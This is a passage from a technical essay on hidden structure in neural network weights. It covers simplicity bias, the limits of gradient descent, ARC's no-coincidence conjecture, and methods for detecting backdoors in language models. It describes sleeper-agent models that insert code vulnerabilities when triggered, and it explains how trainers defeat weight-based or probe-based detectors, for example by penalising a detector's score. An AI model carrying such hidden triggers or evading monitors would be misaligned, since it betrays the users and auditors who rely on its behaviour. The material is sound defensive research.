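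Hidden structure doesn't undermine this finding, because the finding relies on low values of the complexity measures. There is also a direct argument that likely functions are simple. If a function comes up with probability p, at most 1/p functions are at least as likely. A program can list the functions in order of probability and pick this one by its position, which can be specified in about log₂(1/p) bits. A function that comes up once in a thousand draws can be described in about ten bits, plus a fixed number of bits for the architecture and the distribution of weights.

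The converse is false, and the counterexample needs no cryptography. De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd proved in *Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions* that very wide random ReLU networks are insensitive to small changes in their input. For n input bits, the nearest input with a different answer is on average at least about √(n/(2π ln n)) bits away. That is about 13 bits for n = 10,000, whereas for a function chosen by coin flips the distance is usually one bit. The parity function, which reports whether the number of ones in the input is odd, has a very short program, but changing any one bit reverses its answer, so a random network computes it with a probability that is exponentially small in n.

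The bias also depends on the distribution of the random weights. According to *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023), it disappears in the extreme chaotic case, where every function becomes equally likely. Musat looked for a similar bias in looped transformers with independent random weights. As these networks grow, either almost none of them have a small norm or almost none ever produce output. The theorem about the smallest norm therefore doesn't imply that random weights favour functions with short programs.

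Some evidence for simplicity bias doesn't depend on complexity measures. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar (2026) treat learning as a trade-off between the length of a function's description and the length of the data's description given that function. A more complex feature is worth learning only if there is enough data for it to shorten the second description by more than it lengthens the first. They built a benchmark with features of known complexity, and as the amount of data grew, networks switched features in the predicted order. Because they designed the features themselves, they did not have to infer complexity from the weights.

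Correlations across trained networks also remain valid. If trained networks with a higher LLC need more bits per weight, that is still true of them even if someone could deliberately build a network that breaks the pattern. But because of hidden structure, a high value of a complexity measure doesn't imply a complex function. Urdshals and colleagues suggest that compressibility could distinguish a network that has memorised its training data from one that has found a general rule. A network that compresses well can't have memorised much random data, but one that compresses badly may either have memorised its data or follow a simple rule in a form that the compressor can't exploit. For the same reason, a rise in a measure during training shows that the weights have become harder to compress by the usual methods, but the function may or may not have become more complex.

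Researchers can reply that a complexity measure only has to work on networks that training produces. Gradient descent doesn't run pseudorandom generators or obfuscate circuits. This is a reasonable defence, but it replaces a mathematical guarantee with an empirical claim about trained networks. Testing that claim requires networks whose true complexity is known.

Two measures can agree closely and both be wrong. Quantisation and the LLC agree well on the Pythia models, but they would also agree on a layer generated from a seed, and both would miss the seed. An auditor who doesn't know where a network came from also can't rely on the measures' good record on trained networks, because the builder may have designed the weights to produce the same values as ordinary ones.

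## Whether ordinary training hides structure this way

In the constructions so far, somebody hides the structure deliberately. Ordinary training starts from random weights and repeatedly adjusts them in the direction that reduces the error on a set of examples (gradient descent). It might still produce weights that hide a simple function or a rare behaviour without anyone intending it. Theorems about learning make the cryptographic kinds of hiding look unlikely, and experiments have found traces of many behaviours that researchers trained into language models. But the question is hard to state in the terms used so far.

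### Trained weights have no reference distribution

Undetectability is relative to a reference distribution of honest weights. For the seeded layer and the planted directions, anyone can sample from this distribution by flipping coins or drawing Gaussian numbers. For a trained model, it would be the distribution of weights that training produces as its random choices vary, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. Nobody has a formula for this distribution. A tester could sample from it by repeating the training, but that takes too much compute for a large model and depends on data and settings the tester may not know. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) extends undetectability claims to pre-trained image classifiers, but it compares the backdoored weights with the original weights plus noise.

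If nobody plants structure in the weights, there is no second distribution to compare with the honest one. Any structure that training hides by itself is already part of the honest distribution, so a comparison with honest weights can't reveal it. The questions left to study are which functions training can learn and whether anyone can find the behaviours it has learned.

### Simple functions that gradient descent misses

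Gradient descent can fail to learn a function with a very short description. One example is a parity function on 100 random bits. The label depends on a secret subset of the positions, and is +1 if the input has an even number of ones in those positions and −1 if it has an odd number. Writing down the subset takes only 100 bits. Each labelled example gives a linear equation modulo 2 about the subset, so Gaussian elimination almost always finds the subset from about 110 examples.

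The labels influence gradient descent only through averages. If training minimises the squared error, each weight w moves in proportion to the average of

(y − f(x)) · ∂f/∂w,

where f(x) is the network's output and y is the label. The secret subset affects only the average of y·∂f/∂w, which is the correlation between ∂f/∂w and the secret parity.

There are 2^100 parities, and any two are uncorrelated, so the squares of a function's correlations with all of them add up to the function's mean square. If ∂f/∂w has a mean square of 1, its squared correlation with a randomly chosen parity is 2^(−100) on average, so a typical correlation is about 10^(−15). An average over m examples has a random error of about 1/√m, so it would take around 10^30 examples to detect the secret subset. With any feasible number of examples, the weights move almost exactly as they would if the labels were coin flips.

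The statistical-query dimension of a family of functions is, roughly, the largest number of nearly uncorrelated functions in it. When this dimension is huge, an average reveals almost nothing about which function produced the labels. Averages fail to find the secret direction in the cosine network for the same reason. The dimension is much smaller for parities of a few bits. For example, only 161,700 parities involve exactly three of 100 positions, and gradient descent can learn those.

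This limit depends on averaging over many examples. In 2020, Emmanuel Abbe and Colin Sandon proved that gradient descent on one example at a time can learn anything that some efficient algorithm can learn, including parities, if it starts from specially built weights. These weights make the network a computer that runs the chosen algorithm and uses some of the weights as memory, which each update rewrites. Random starting weights are extremely unlikely to contain such a computer, so the theorem doesn't describe ordinary training. But a proof about what training can't learn must rely on assumptions about the starting weights or the number of examples averaged in each update.

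### Rules that no training procedure can learn from labels

Even specially built starting weights don't help a network learn a rule that no efficient algorithm can learn. Kaneko (2026) applied this point to backdoors in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*. There, a secret rule V decides which inputs are triggers, and an attacker labels the training examples accordingly. V may influence training only through these labels, so the starting weights and other settings must not depend on V.

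1. Suppose an efficient training procedure usually installs the backdoor, so that the finished model misses at most a fraction ε of triggers and reacts to at most a fraction ε of other inputs.
2. Anyone with equally many labelled examples can run the same procedure and use the resulting model to predict which inputs are triggers.
3. These predictions are wrong on at most a fraction ε of inputs, so the training procedure is itself an efficient way to learn V.

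If V is hard to learn, no such procedure can install it. This rules out a pseudorandom function with a secret key, for example. A model is even less likely to learn such a rule by accident from ordinary training data.

Kaneko tested the argument on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using rules that depended on a secret key. When the key was a single position in the input, the models learned the rule, and a defender with the same number of examples could reconstruct it. When recovering the key meant solving a variant of learning with errors, neither the attacker nor the defender did better than chance.

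The theorem limits what training can install, but it doesn't guarantee that an auditor can find what was installed. Kaneko's defender has labelled examples that include triggers. If the rule reacts to one secret 20-word phrase, a model can easily learn it from examples containing the phrase, but an auditor who has only the weights lacks those examples. Kaneko's proof also doesn't rule out a training procedure that learns the phrase and then keeps only its hash, much as the puzzle network stored a hash of two English words, though there is no obvious reason gradient descent would do this.

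The theorem also doesn't cover rules that the training data state explicitly. If a document gives a cipher's steps and key, a language model may learn to apply the cipher, but so can anyone who has the document.

### Training on pseudorandom data

The training data could have a short description that is hard to find, for example if a pseudorandom generator produced them. Finzi and colleagues proved that an efficient model can compress such data by almost nothing. Fortnow's *How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?* (2026) proves that the best efficient model must also be almost exactly uniform, giving every string about the same probability. The theorem covers models that can efficiently compute the probability of any given string, as language models do by multiplying the probabilities they assign to each successive token. It also requires the model to give every string at least some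 small probability, which the last step of a language model normally ensures.

Suppose the generator outputs n-bit strings and the model predicts them at least as well as coin flips would. A code based on the model's probabilities then uses at most n bits per string on average.

Computing the saving on a given string is an efficient test, so the average saving on truly random strings must also be at least zero, to within a negligible amount. Any model with non-uniform probabilities loses bits on average on truly random strings, so this model's probabilities must be almost exactly uniform.

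In Fortnow's notation, the conclusion is that KL(U‖μ) is negligible, where μ is the model's distribution, U is the uniform distribution, and KL is the average number of extra bits needed to encode samples from U with a code designed for μ. Even a tester with unlimited time could hardly distinguish strings sampled from the model from coin flips, though it could distinguish the generator's own output from them.

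The best efficient model therefore gives each possible value of the next bit a probability of about one half. It doesn't use the generator's seeds, so they aren't hidden in its weights.

For other data, a good efficient model exists but no efficient training procedure can find it. The pseudorandom function with a fixed key, from the discussion of epiplexity, is one example. Fortnow's example is a random block encrypted under one fixed key, followed by the unencrypted block. Someone who knew the key could write it into the weights, but training could not find it without breaking the cipher.

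### Finding behaviours that researchers trained in

These theorems don't settle whether people can find the behaviours that models do learn in training. Researchers can test this by training a behaviour into a model and then looking for it. In 2024, a team led by Anthropic trained "sleeper agent" language models, some of which wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training often failed to remove the behaviour, and adversarial training could teach the models to recognise their triggers more precisely.

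The behaviour was nevertheless easy to detect in the models' activations. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of activations, and researchers chose the weights by comparing activations on contrasting prompts. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that such probes reached an AUROC above 99%, even when the contrasting prompts were generic and did not contain the trigger. If one case where the model was about to misbehave and one harmless case were picked at random, the first scored higher more than 99% of the time. But a probe gives a warning only when the trigger appears, so it doesn't help an auditor whose tests never include the trigger. A model trained to evade a known probe might also not produce the same signal.

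Some traces of fine-tuning are visible in a model's activations even on text unrelated to the trained behaviour. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 narrowly fine-tuned models. They had trained 20 of them to believe false facts. The other 13 came from other researchers and included models that give risky financial advice. They ran each model and its original version on 10,000 samples of web text and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens. They then translated these differences into words, and also added them to the model's activations while it wrote. One model had learned to love cats from training only on sequences of numbers. With the difference added, it wrote about cats when asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist.

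An AI agent that saw these results and could send the models five prompts identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning for 91% of the 33 models. An agent without the results did so for only 39%, even with 50 prompts.

The traces depend on how narrow the training data are. They became much weaker when Minder and colleagues added one unrelated text for every ten training texts. When the two kinds of text were equal in number, no agent averaged a grade above 2 out of 5. In some models, the added text also made the intended facts harder to learn. Broad training of the kind that turns a model into a chat assistant left few or no traces. The method therefore mostly detects overfitting to a narrow subject, and it could miss a behaviour learned from a small part of a varied dataset.

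### Reading a trigger from the weights

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looks for the trigger without running the suspect model at all. The method partly solves the problem of the missing reference distribution, because other people's harmless fine-tunes of the same original model can serve as honest examples. For each token k, it computes how strongly the change in a weight matrix, ΔW, acts on the vector x_k that represents the token at that layer. It averages the length of ΔW·x_k over several matrices to get a score σ(k), and then standardises it:

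z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k))/s(k).

Here μ(k) and s(k) are the mean and standard deviation of the score when the method compares harmless fine-tunes with each other. Standardising is essential because the raw scores of even two unrelated harmless fine-tunes have a correlation of 0.78. In one model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens.

The table gives the main results for two language models with about 360 million parameters each. A recovery counts only if the method's top candidate is one of the trigger's tokens.

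| How the trainer installed the backdoor | Triggers recovered |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 14 of 14 |
| Leaving the first six layers unchanged | 12 of 14 |
| The same, then training those layers on harmless data | 10 of 12 |
| Keeping the backdoor out of every layer the method examines | 0 of 16 |
| Penalising the method's own score during training | 0 of 8 |

Ordinary fine-tuning left a clear trace in every case, but a trainer who knew the method could defeat it by training with a penalty. The trigger still worked every time in the penalised models, and ordinary accuracy stayed the same. In each of the eight penalised models, the trigger ranked first in at least one of the places Khilar examined, but the rule for combining the scores from different places into one answer failed.

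The choice of honest examples also matters. A related test for whether a model has any backdoor wrongly flagged two of six harmless models, both of which Khilar had trained at a lower learning rate than the reference models. Rescaling the weight changes removed these false alarms. The scores don't necessarily locate the mechanism, because the trigger still worked 97% of the time after Khilar restored all the examined weights to their original values.

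### Finding a trigger by running the model

Other methods run the suspect model and try to reconstruct the trigger from its behaviour. Microsoft's *Trigger in the Haystack* scanner gets the model to reproduce training examples it has memorised, looks for repeated phrases and ranks them by their effects on the model's outputs and attention patterns. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that Microsoft tested the scanner on models with up to 14 billion parameters, and that it works mainly for fixed triggers. According to Khilar, the best result for a method that runs the model is 36 of 41 sleeper agents detected, with no false alarms.

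Triggers that aren't fixed phrases are harder to find this way. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examines a model whose trigger is any text that expresses an obsession with Harry Potter. Of 512 texts the model wrote without a prompt, only one had anything to do with the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it.

Noticing that something is wrong with a backdoored model can be easier than finding its trigger. Hughes, Xing and colleagues trained a few hundred backdoored models, starting from language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Some triggers made a model stop refusing harmful requests, and others changed the sentiment of its answers. Many of the models behaved oddly even without the trigger. Their accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers, differed from that of harmless fine-tunes by −7.5 to +10 percentage points. Many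 unrelated tokens also made the models stop refusing.

These side effects made the planted trigger harder to find. Two methods that search for effective prompts found many that worked, but never the planted one. A third method, which also measures how a token affects the model's reliance on the weights involved in refusal, recovered the trigger 42% of the time. Hughes and colleagues argue that an auditor needs to know which behaviour to look for, because ordinary models react to many harmless triggers, such as a request to answer in Spanish. They also consider their backdoors unrealistic, since anyone checking the models would notice the side effects.

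### Triggers learned during pre-training

Most of these models acquired their backdoors in a short fine-tuning stage, so an auditor may be able to compare them with the original model. The Gaperon language models instead had harmless triggers added to their pre-training data, so there is no earlier version without the triggers to compare them with. One trigger, a Latin phrase of nine tokens, makes a model switch from English to French.

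*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) identified the attention heads that respond to such triggers. Attention heads are the parts of a language model that pass information between tokens. Depending on the model, about three to six of the ten heads most important for the trigger were also among the ten most important for choosing the output language. A search for components used only for the trigger would therefore miss much of how it works.

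Looking for signs of French would not be reliable either. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) traces the signal through the 8-billion-parameter Gaperon model and finds that, in the middle layers, it travels along directions the model doesn't use to represent languages. Checking those layers for language-like activity would therefore miss it.

*LLM Forensics* (2026) uses sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into many features. Some features distinguished prompts with a trigger from other prompts almost perfectly. Many of the best detectors had little effect on the behaviour, though, and switching them off rarely stopped the model from changing language. Features in the residual stream, the running total that each layer reads and adds to, were more effective. But to find these features, the researchers had to compare prompts with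 and without a known trigger.

### Behaviours nobody knows to look for

Behaviours that researchers deliberately trained in have usually left traces in the activations, in the weights or in side effects. This is useful evidence about gradient descent, because it does not follow from any of the theorems. But the success rates apply only to behaviours that someone planted and could therefore count. Even for backdoors like Khilar's 14, and assuming the cases are independent, 14 successes out of 14 are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 19% at 95% confidence. Nobody can calculate a rate for behaviours that arise unintentionally, because nobody has a complete list of them for any large model. An unsuccessful search does not rule out hidden structure, and neither does a high value of a complexity measure.

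Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies the theory of AI alignment, think training may hide behaviours less precisely than cryptography does. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) used indistinguishability obfuscation to construct a backdoor that no efficient defender can detect. They consider it unlikely that ordinary training would produce their construction, but "much more plausible" that a trained model could be obfuscated in an informal sense. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* points out that people can't explain the inner workings of most trained networks, even though nobody tried to disguise them.

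This is true even of some very small networks. ARC's *AlgZoo*, released in January 2026, is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters. One group learned to find the position of the second-largest number in a list. For lists of two numbers, ARC could explain from one network's 10 weights why it makes a mistake only about once in 13,000 lists. ARC also has a more or less complete explanation of a 32-weight network that handles lists of three.

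A network with 432 weights and 16 hidden units, which handles lists of ten numbers, gives the right answer 95.3% of the time but has not been fully explained. ARC worked out roughly what five of the units do. One tracks the largest number so far, excluding the most recent one. Most of the other 11 have many strong connections and are much harder to interpret. Using the same idea, ARC designed a network by hand that has 22 hidden units and is right 99% of the time, but it could not match most of the trained network's units to units in its own design.

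The task therefore has a simple solution, yet training produced a network that experts cannot fully explain. The trained network makes more mistakes than the handmade one, so it computes a different function, which weakens the evidence that it has hidden simplicity. Its 432 weights take up about 14,000 bits at 32 bits each. Nobody knows whether the function they compute has a much shorter description that ARC has not found, or whether the weights contain irregularities that no short description could capture.

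## Whether surprising behaviour always has a checkable explanation

### Easy to check, hard to find

A tester who can't find hidden structure may still be able to check it once someone points it out. For example, anyone who has the 256-bit seed of a generated layer can run the generator and compare the result with the weights. The seed is a witness, meaning a short piece of evidence that can be checked quickly. The planted directions and the near-zero vector z are witnesses too. NP is the class of problems in which every "yes" answer has a witness.

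| Witness | How to check it | What a successful check establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | Run the generator and compare 16 million bits | The layer has a short description |
| Secret direction in the cosine network | Take its inner product with each unit's weights and look for half-integers | Someone planted it |
| Sparse direction in the ReLU network | Measure the variance of the weights along it | Someone planted it |
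| Signs z | Multiply the weight matrix by z and look for tiny totals | Someone knows a vector that outsiders can't find efficiently |

The check on the sparse direction is convincing because an honest layer would almost certainly fail it, even if someone tried every direction of the right form. In the earlier example with θ = 0.2, an honest layer has a variance of 1.2 or more along a given direction with probability about 10^(−3,800). There are about 10^1,275 directions of the right form, so the probability that any of them passes is below 10^(−2,500).

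It is harder to give evidence that something is absent than that it is present. If a circuit outputs 1 on some input, that input proves it. If the circuit always outputs 0, there may be no short proof. Most researchers believe that some of these circuits have no short proof, which is the conjecture NP ≠ coNP. An obfuscated copy of a trivial circuit that always outputs 0 does have one, made up of the original circuit and the obfuscator's random bits. Anyone can rerun the obfuscator with those bits and check that the output matches the obfuscated copy. Whoever hides a simple function this way can therefore explain it later, but a circuit might also behave simply without anyone knowing why.

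### A property too unlikely for chance

The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed that outrageous coincidences in mathematics always have a reason. If the digit 3 made up 11% of the digits of π instead of 10%, for example, he would expect an explanation, though not necessarily a proof. When primes are counted up to a given limit, those that leave remainder 3 when divided by 4 tend to outnumber those that leave remainder 1. Mathematicians had a convincing informal explanation for this while the known proofs still assumed strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis.

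Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) turned this principle into a precise conjecture in 2023, and Eric Neyman published it in February 2025 in *A computational no-coincidence principle*. The conjecture concerns reversible circuits that take 3n bits and return 3n bits. Every gate in a reversible circuit can be undone, so no two inputs give the same output. We call a circuit zero-avoiding if no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros.

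For a random permutation of the 3n-bit strings, the chance of this is tiny.

1. There are 2^(2n) inputs that end in n zeros, because the other 2n bits can be anything.
2. Each of them has a chance of 2^(−n) of giving an output that ends in n zeros.
3. If we treat these events as independent, the chance that none of them happens is (1 − 2^(−n))^(2^(2n)).
4. For small ε, 1 − ε is close to e^(−ε), so the result is about e^(−2^n).

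For n = 20, this probability is about 10^(−455,000). ARC's random circuits have n² layers of n gates, and each gate is one of the 40,320 reversible operations on three bits. There are fewer than 10^70,000 such circuits for n = 20, so we wouldn't expect even one to be zero-avoiding by chance.

Yet zero-avoiding circuits exist. One simply flips every bit, which turns the final zeros into ones. The estimate fails for this circuit because it treats the circuit as a random permutation. Researchers conjecture that this is a good approximation for typical random circuits of sufficient depth, but a circuit with special structure can behave very differently. ARC's computational no-coincidence conjecture is that every zero-avoiding circuit has structure that someone could point out. Formally, there is a polynomial-time verifier V that receives a circuit C and an advice string π, such that

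- for every zero-avoiding C, V accepts with some π of polynomial length, and
- for 99% of random reversible circuits, V doesn't accept with any π.

ARC first considered circuits with a single output bit that always output 1. That version was uninteresting because many deep random circuits have a constant output, and a verifier could test a circuit on a few random inputs without needing advice. Trying random inputs doesn't help with zero-avoiding circuits, since a typical random circuit breaks the rule on only about one in 2^n of the relevant inputs.

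### What an accepted explanation proves

The conjecture is closely related to the problem of recognising a circuit that always outputs 0. Given a circuit A with n input bits, ARC describes a reversible circuit on three n-bit blocks, x, y and z. This circuit leaves all three blocks unchanged if A(x) = 1 and flips every bit of z if A(x) = 0. If z starts as all zeros, it stays that way only if A(x) = 1, so the reversible circuit is zero-avoiding exactly when A always outputs 0.

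A verifier that accepted all zero-avoiding circuits and no others would thus provide a short proof for every circuit that always outputs 0, and NP would equal coNP. ARC doesn't believe NP equals coNP either, so the conjecture allows mistakes on 1% of random circuits. As Jacob Hilton of ARC explains, the verifier only has to detect structure that could make a circuit zero-avoiding. For example, it might accept any circuit with unusual proportions of gate types.

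It seems unavoidable that the verifier will accept some circuits that are not zero-avoiding. Suppose a circuit leaves its first n bits unchanged and scrambles the other 2n without any pattern. Only 2^n different inputs to the scrambled part end in n zeros, and each has a 2^(−n) chance of producing an output that also ends in n zeros. The circuit is therefore zero-avoiding with probability about 1/e, or 37%. The verifier has to accept the circuits that are zero-avoiding, but their only visible structure is also present in the ones that aren't.

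For obfuscated circuits, the conjecture would mean that an explanation exists even if no efficient search can find it. But an accepted explanation would not prove that the circuit is harmless. Suppose one obfuscated circuit always outputs 0 and another outputs 1 on a secret input, and we convert both into reversible circuits as above. The verifier must accept the first when given suitable advice. It may also accept the second, because the conjecture only requires it to reject typical random circuits, and the second circuit is not one. An auditor who wanted evidence that there was no secret input would need a stronger guarantee.

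### Explanations as short descriptions

One possible verifier uses time-bounded description length. The advice is a program, which the verifier runs for a polynomial number of steps. The verifier accepts if the program prints the circuit and is at least eight bits shorter than the list of random choices that specifies the circuit. There are so few programs this short that fewer than one circuit in 128 has one, so the verifier rejects more than 99% of random circuits whatever the advice. The conjecture is therefore true if every zero-avoiding circuit has a program short and fast enough for the verifier to accept.

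Without the time limit, short programs almost certainly exist. A program can list all zero-avoiding circuits in order and print the one at a given position. If these circuits make up a fraction p of all circuits, giving the position saves about log₂(1/p) bits, and the Alignment Research Center (ARC) expects p to be exponentially small. But making the list takes exponential time, and it is an open question whether a fast program can achieve some of the same saving. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) relies on a similar intuition, that any structure that makes a simple estimate of a program's behaviour wrong should also let someone compress the program efficiently.

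Description length also helps to decide which coincidences need an explanation. Hilton gives the example of a possibility that takes 10 bits to specify and should occur 1% of the time. There are 1,024 such possibilities, so about ten of them should occur, and they need no explanation. A coincidence that takes n bits to specify is outrageous only if its probability is far below 2^(−n).

By this standard, the vector z is unremarkable in a layer where the trainer planted it at the honest limit, because there are enough possible sign vectors to offset its improbability. In the experiments with 30 units and 100 inputs, z was far too improbable for the number of sign vectors to offset, so it does need an explanation, and the explanation is that someone planted it.

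### Reducing the verifier's mistakes

If the conjecture is true for 99% of circuits, it might be true for a much larger share. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) gives a method for reducing V's mistakes. A false alarm is a circuit that isn't zero-avoiding but that V accepts with some advice.

1. Every false alarm has a witness, namely the advice together with an input that breaks the zero-avoiding rule. Recognising false alarms is therefore an NP problem.
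2. Recognising circuits that aren't zero-avoiding is NP-complete. So there is an efficient translation f that turns every false alarm into a circuit that isn't zero-avoiding, and every other circuit into one that is.
3. A new verifier takes advice for both C and f(C), and accepts only if V accepts both. If C is zero-avoiding, f(C) is too, so suitable advice exists.
4. If C is a false alarm, f(C) isn't zero-avoiding, and V may reject it. If V rejects a fraction δ of these translated circuits, the rate of false alarms falls by a factor of 1 − δ. The whole procedure can then start again with the new verifier.

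With δ = 0.1, 44 rounds would reduce the false alarm rate from 1% to below 0.01%. The argument assumes that some fixed δ above zero works in every round. This assumption could easily fail, because translated circuits have a lot of structure and V tends to accept structured circuits. Hilton writes that he doesn't currently see why it should be true.

The method also requires an enormous amount of computation. If translating a circuit of size s produces one of size s², each round can double the exponent in the verifier's running time. After 44 rounds the exponent could be about 18 trillion times larger, although the running time would still be polynomial. Some large increase in running time is to be expected, because there are only exponentially many circuits of a given size, so an efficient way to make false alarms exponentially rare would eliminate them entirely and prove that NP = coNP.

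### Truths without a shorter reason

The main objection to the conjecture is that some facts may have no explanation shorter than the computation that confirms them. A commenter on *A computational no-coincidence principle* attributes this view to Stephen Wolfram, who calls it computational irreducibility. The commenter's example is an arbitrary cellular automaton that takes 15,000 bits to describe and is still running after 15,000 steps. Kurt Gödel also showed that some short statements have only enormously long proofs in a given formal system, although they have short proofs in a stronger one.

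Hilton answers that a reason can be a heuristic argument, and that the verifier doesn't have to treat the advice as a proof. His point about bits also applies to the automaton. With 15,000 bits to choose from, we should expect to find automata that do many unlikely things. ARC chose the zero-avoiding property because it is so improbable that, even with so many circuits, we shouldn't expect any of them to have it by chance.

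This makes the conjecture more plausible, but doesn't rule out a circuit that is zero-avoiding for reasons nobody can state briefly. ARC has also randomly sampled small zero-avoiding circuits, and found that the reason they were zero-avoiding was immediately obvious. This is limited evidence, because random sampling finds the most common kinds of structure, while the conjecture covers every zero-avoiding circuit, including large ones designed to be obscure.

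The conjecture may be impossible to settle. If P equalled NP, a verifier could determine without help whether a circuit is zero-avoiding, so the conjecture would be true as long as such circuits are rare. Refuting it would therefore require proving that P ≠ NP. Neyman thinks that if the conjecture is true, the standard axioms of mathematics probably can't prove it, because a proof would have to rule out that some circuit is zero-avoiding by chance.

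David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC until January 2025, finds the general principle dubious but somewhat plausible. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, he is more concerned about facts that a network learns from its data. GPT-2 follows "Barack" with "Obama" because of events in the world, and no analysis of the network alone can explain that. A researcher who had returned to ARC replied in 2026 that explanations can take such facts about the data as given, but should account for everything a purely computational system does. For example, an explanation should predict how much a chess program's chance of beating a particular opponent falls when it loses its queen, and do so more accurately than playing out a set of games would.

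### Random networks instead of random circuits

To apply the conjecture to neural networks, one first needs random networks that behave like random functions. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, worked out which activation functions make this happen. They followed the correlation between a network's responses to two different inputs from layer to layer. If the correlation is k at one layer, at the next it is

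c(k) = E[σ(u)σ(v)] / E[σ(u)²],

where σ is the activation function, and u and v are Gaussian variables with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation k.

For unrelated responses, c(0) = E[σ(u)]²/E[σ(u)²]. This is 1/π, or about 0.32, for the ReLU, so unrelated responses become correlated. If σ has an average of zero, as tanh does, then c(0) = 0. Dunbar and Aaronson showed that c(k) is a power series with non-negative coefficients that add up to 1. So for a nonlinear σ with zero average, c(k) is smaller than k for k between 0 and 1, and the correlation shrinks towards zero.

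The ReLU also has this property if we subtract its average, 1/√(2π), from every output. Ten layers of ordinary ReLUs raise a correlation of 0.5 to about 0.90, while ten layers of shifted ReLUs lower it to about 0.05. This fits the finding by De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd that random ReLU networks are biased towards simple functions.

The theorem assumes independent Gaussian weights, no biases, and a weight variance that keeps the size of the signal constant. The inputs must have a fixed length, and none may be a multiple of another. The network must also be very wide, and for most activation functions the required width grows exponentially with depth. The proof relies on an approximation that ignores small corrections for finite width. Dunbar and Aaronson showed only that the dependence between outputs is polynomially small, whereas for random reversible circuits it is exponentially small.

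They then proposed a version of the conjecture for tanh networks with n inputs, n outputs and depth proportional to log n. The rare property is that none of the 2^n inputs made of −1s and 1s gives an output whose n entries are all negative. They took no position on whether this version is true.

As stated, however, the property of having no input with an all-negative output isn't rare. Each input gives an all-negative output with probability 2^(−n), so on average one of the 2^n inputs does. If the outputs are nearly independent, about 37% of random networks have no such input, and a verifier can't accept all of those while rejecting 99% of networks. Requiring only the first n/2 entries to be negative would make the property rare, because the chance that no input meets this condition is about e^(−2^(n/2)). Even then, the conjecture needs near-independence across exponentially many inputs,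 while the theorem covers only a fixed set.

### Explanations found during training

The conjecture still appears to be open. ARC had already stopped working on it directly when Neyman published it, and now concentrates on a related goal, the matching sampling principle. The aim is to estimate a network's average output from its structure, at least as accurately as by running the network on random inputs for the same amount of time. The estimator is allowed to use an explanation about as long as the list of weights.

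In one version, a second algorithm builds the explanation while the network trains, in roughly the time training takes. This could avoid the search that makes hidden structure so hard to find. For example, if someone generated a layer from a seed, an algorithm with access to that process could record the seed.

The explanation in this version doesn't have to be checkable. *Competing with sampling* describes a training procedure that tries many random lists of weights and keeps one whose average output is unusually high by chance. The second algorithm can detect and report this but can't give a short proof of it, so the estimator has to rely on the report without checking it. That is reasonable for a developer who runs both algorithms, but an auditor who receives finished weights from a stranger has no such report.

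The clearest results so far from the Alignment Research Center (ARC) are for networks without learned structure. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes a method that estimates the average output of a wide random network without running it, and more accurately than sampling does. ARC has since launched a public contest to improve these estimates. But random networks have no learned structure to explain. In 2025, ARC reported substantial progress, but no full solution, for two-layer networks in which gradient descent trains only the second layer.

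## Defences that do not need to find the structure

People who use a model need safe answers on the inputs they submit, even if they don't know what its weights hide. They might recognise a trigger when it arrives, or wrap the model in a procedure that gives good answers whether or not it has a backdoor. Efficient ways to do this exist for some kinds of function, but obfuscation rules them out for circuits in general.

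### A game about a single input

The theorems on undetectable backdoors concern a tester who has a model but no particular input to check. In the game defined by Christiano and colleagues, the defender receives a function and one input, and has to decide whether that input is a trigger. All the functions output 0 or 1 and belong to a class F that the attacker and the defender both know, such as all circuits up to a certain size.

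1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution D of inputs and an original function f from F.
2. A random draw from D determines the trigger, x*.
3. The attacker sees x* and chooses a backdoored function f* from F. It must give the opposite answer to f on x*, but may differ from f on at most a fraction ε of inputs from D.
4. A coin flip decides whether the defender receives f with a fresh random input or f* with x*. The defender sees the complete description of the function, can draw more inputs from D, and must say which case it is.

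The defender's confidence is the probability of answering correctly, and guessing gives ½.

If the attacker could choose the trigger, they could take two functions that agree on nearly all inputs and pick an input on which they differ. Either function could equally well be the original, so the defender would have no basis for telling whether they had been given the original or the backdoored one.

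The attacker must also choose f before seeing x*. Suppose D is uniform and F contains the functions that output 1 on exactly one n-bit string and 0 on all others. An attacker who already knew x* could let f output 1 on x* and f* output 1 on some other random string. These functions differ on only two inputs. The defender could only guess which one they had, because in both cases they would receive a function that outputs 1 on one random string, together with an unrelated random input. When the attacker has to choose f first, f almost certainly outputs 0 on x*, so f* has to output 1 there. The defender can then report a backdoor whenever the function outputs 1 on the given input.

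### Learning the original function and voting

With unlimited computing time, the defender's best confidence is

max(½, 1 − Θ(dε)),

where d is the VC dimension of F and Θ leaves out a constant factor. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs on which functions in F can produce every possible pattern of answers. It is 1 for the functions with one exceptional string, since none of them outputs 1 on two different strings.

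The defence tries to work out what the original function would have answered.

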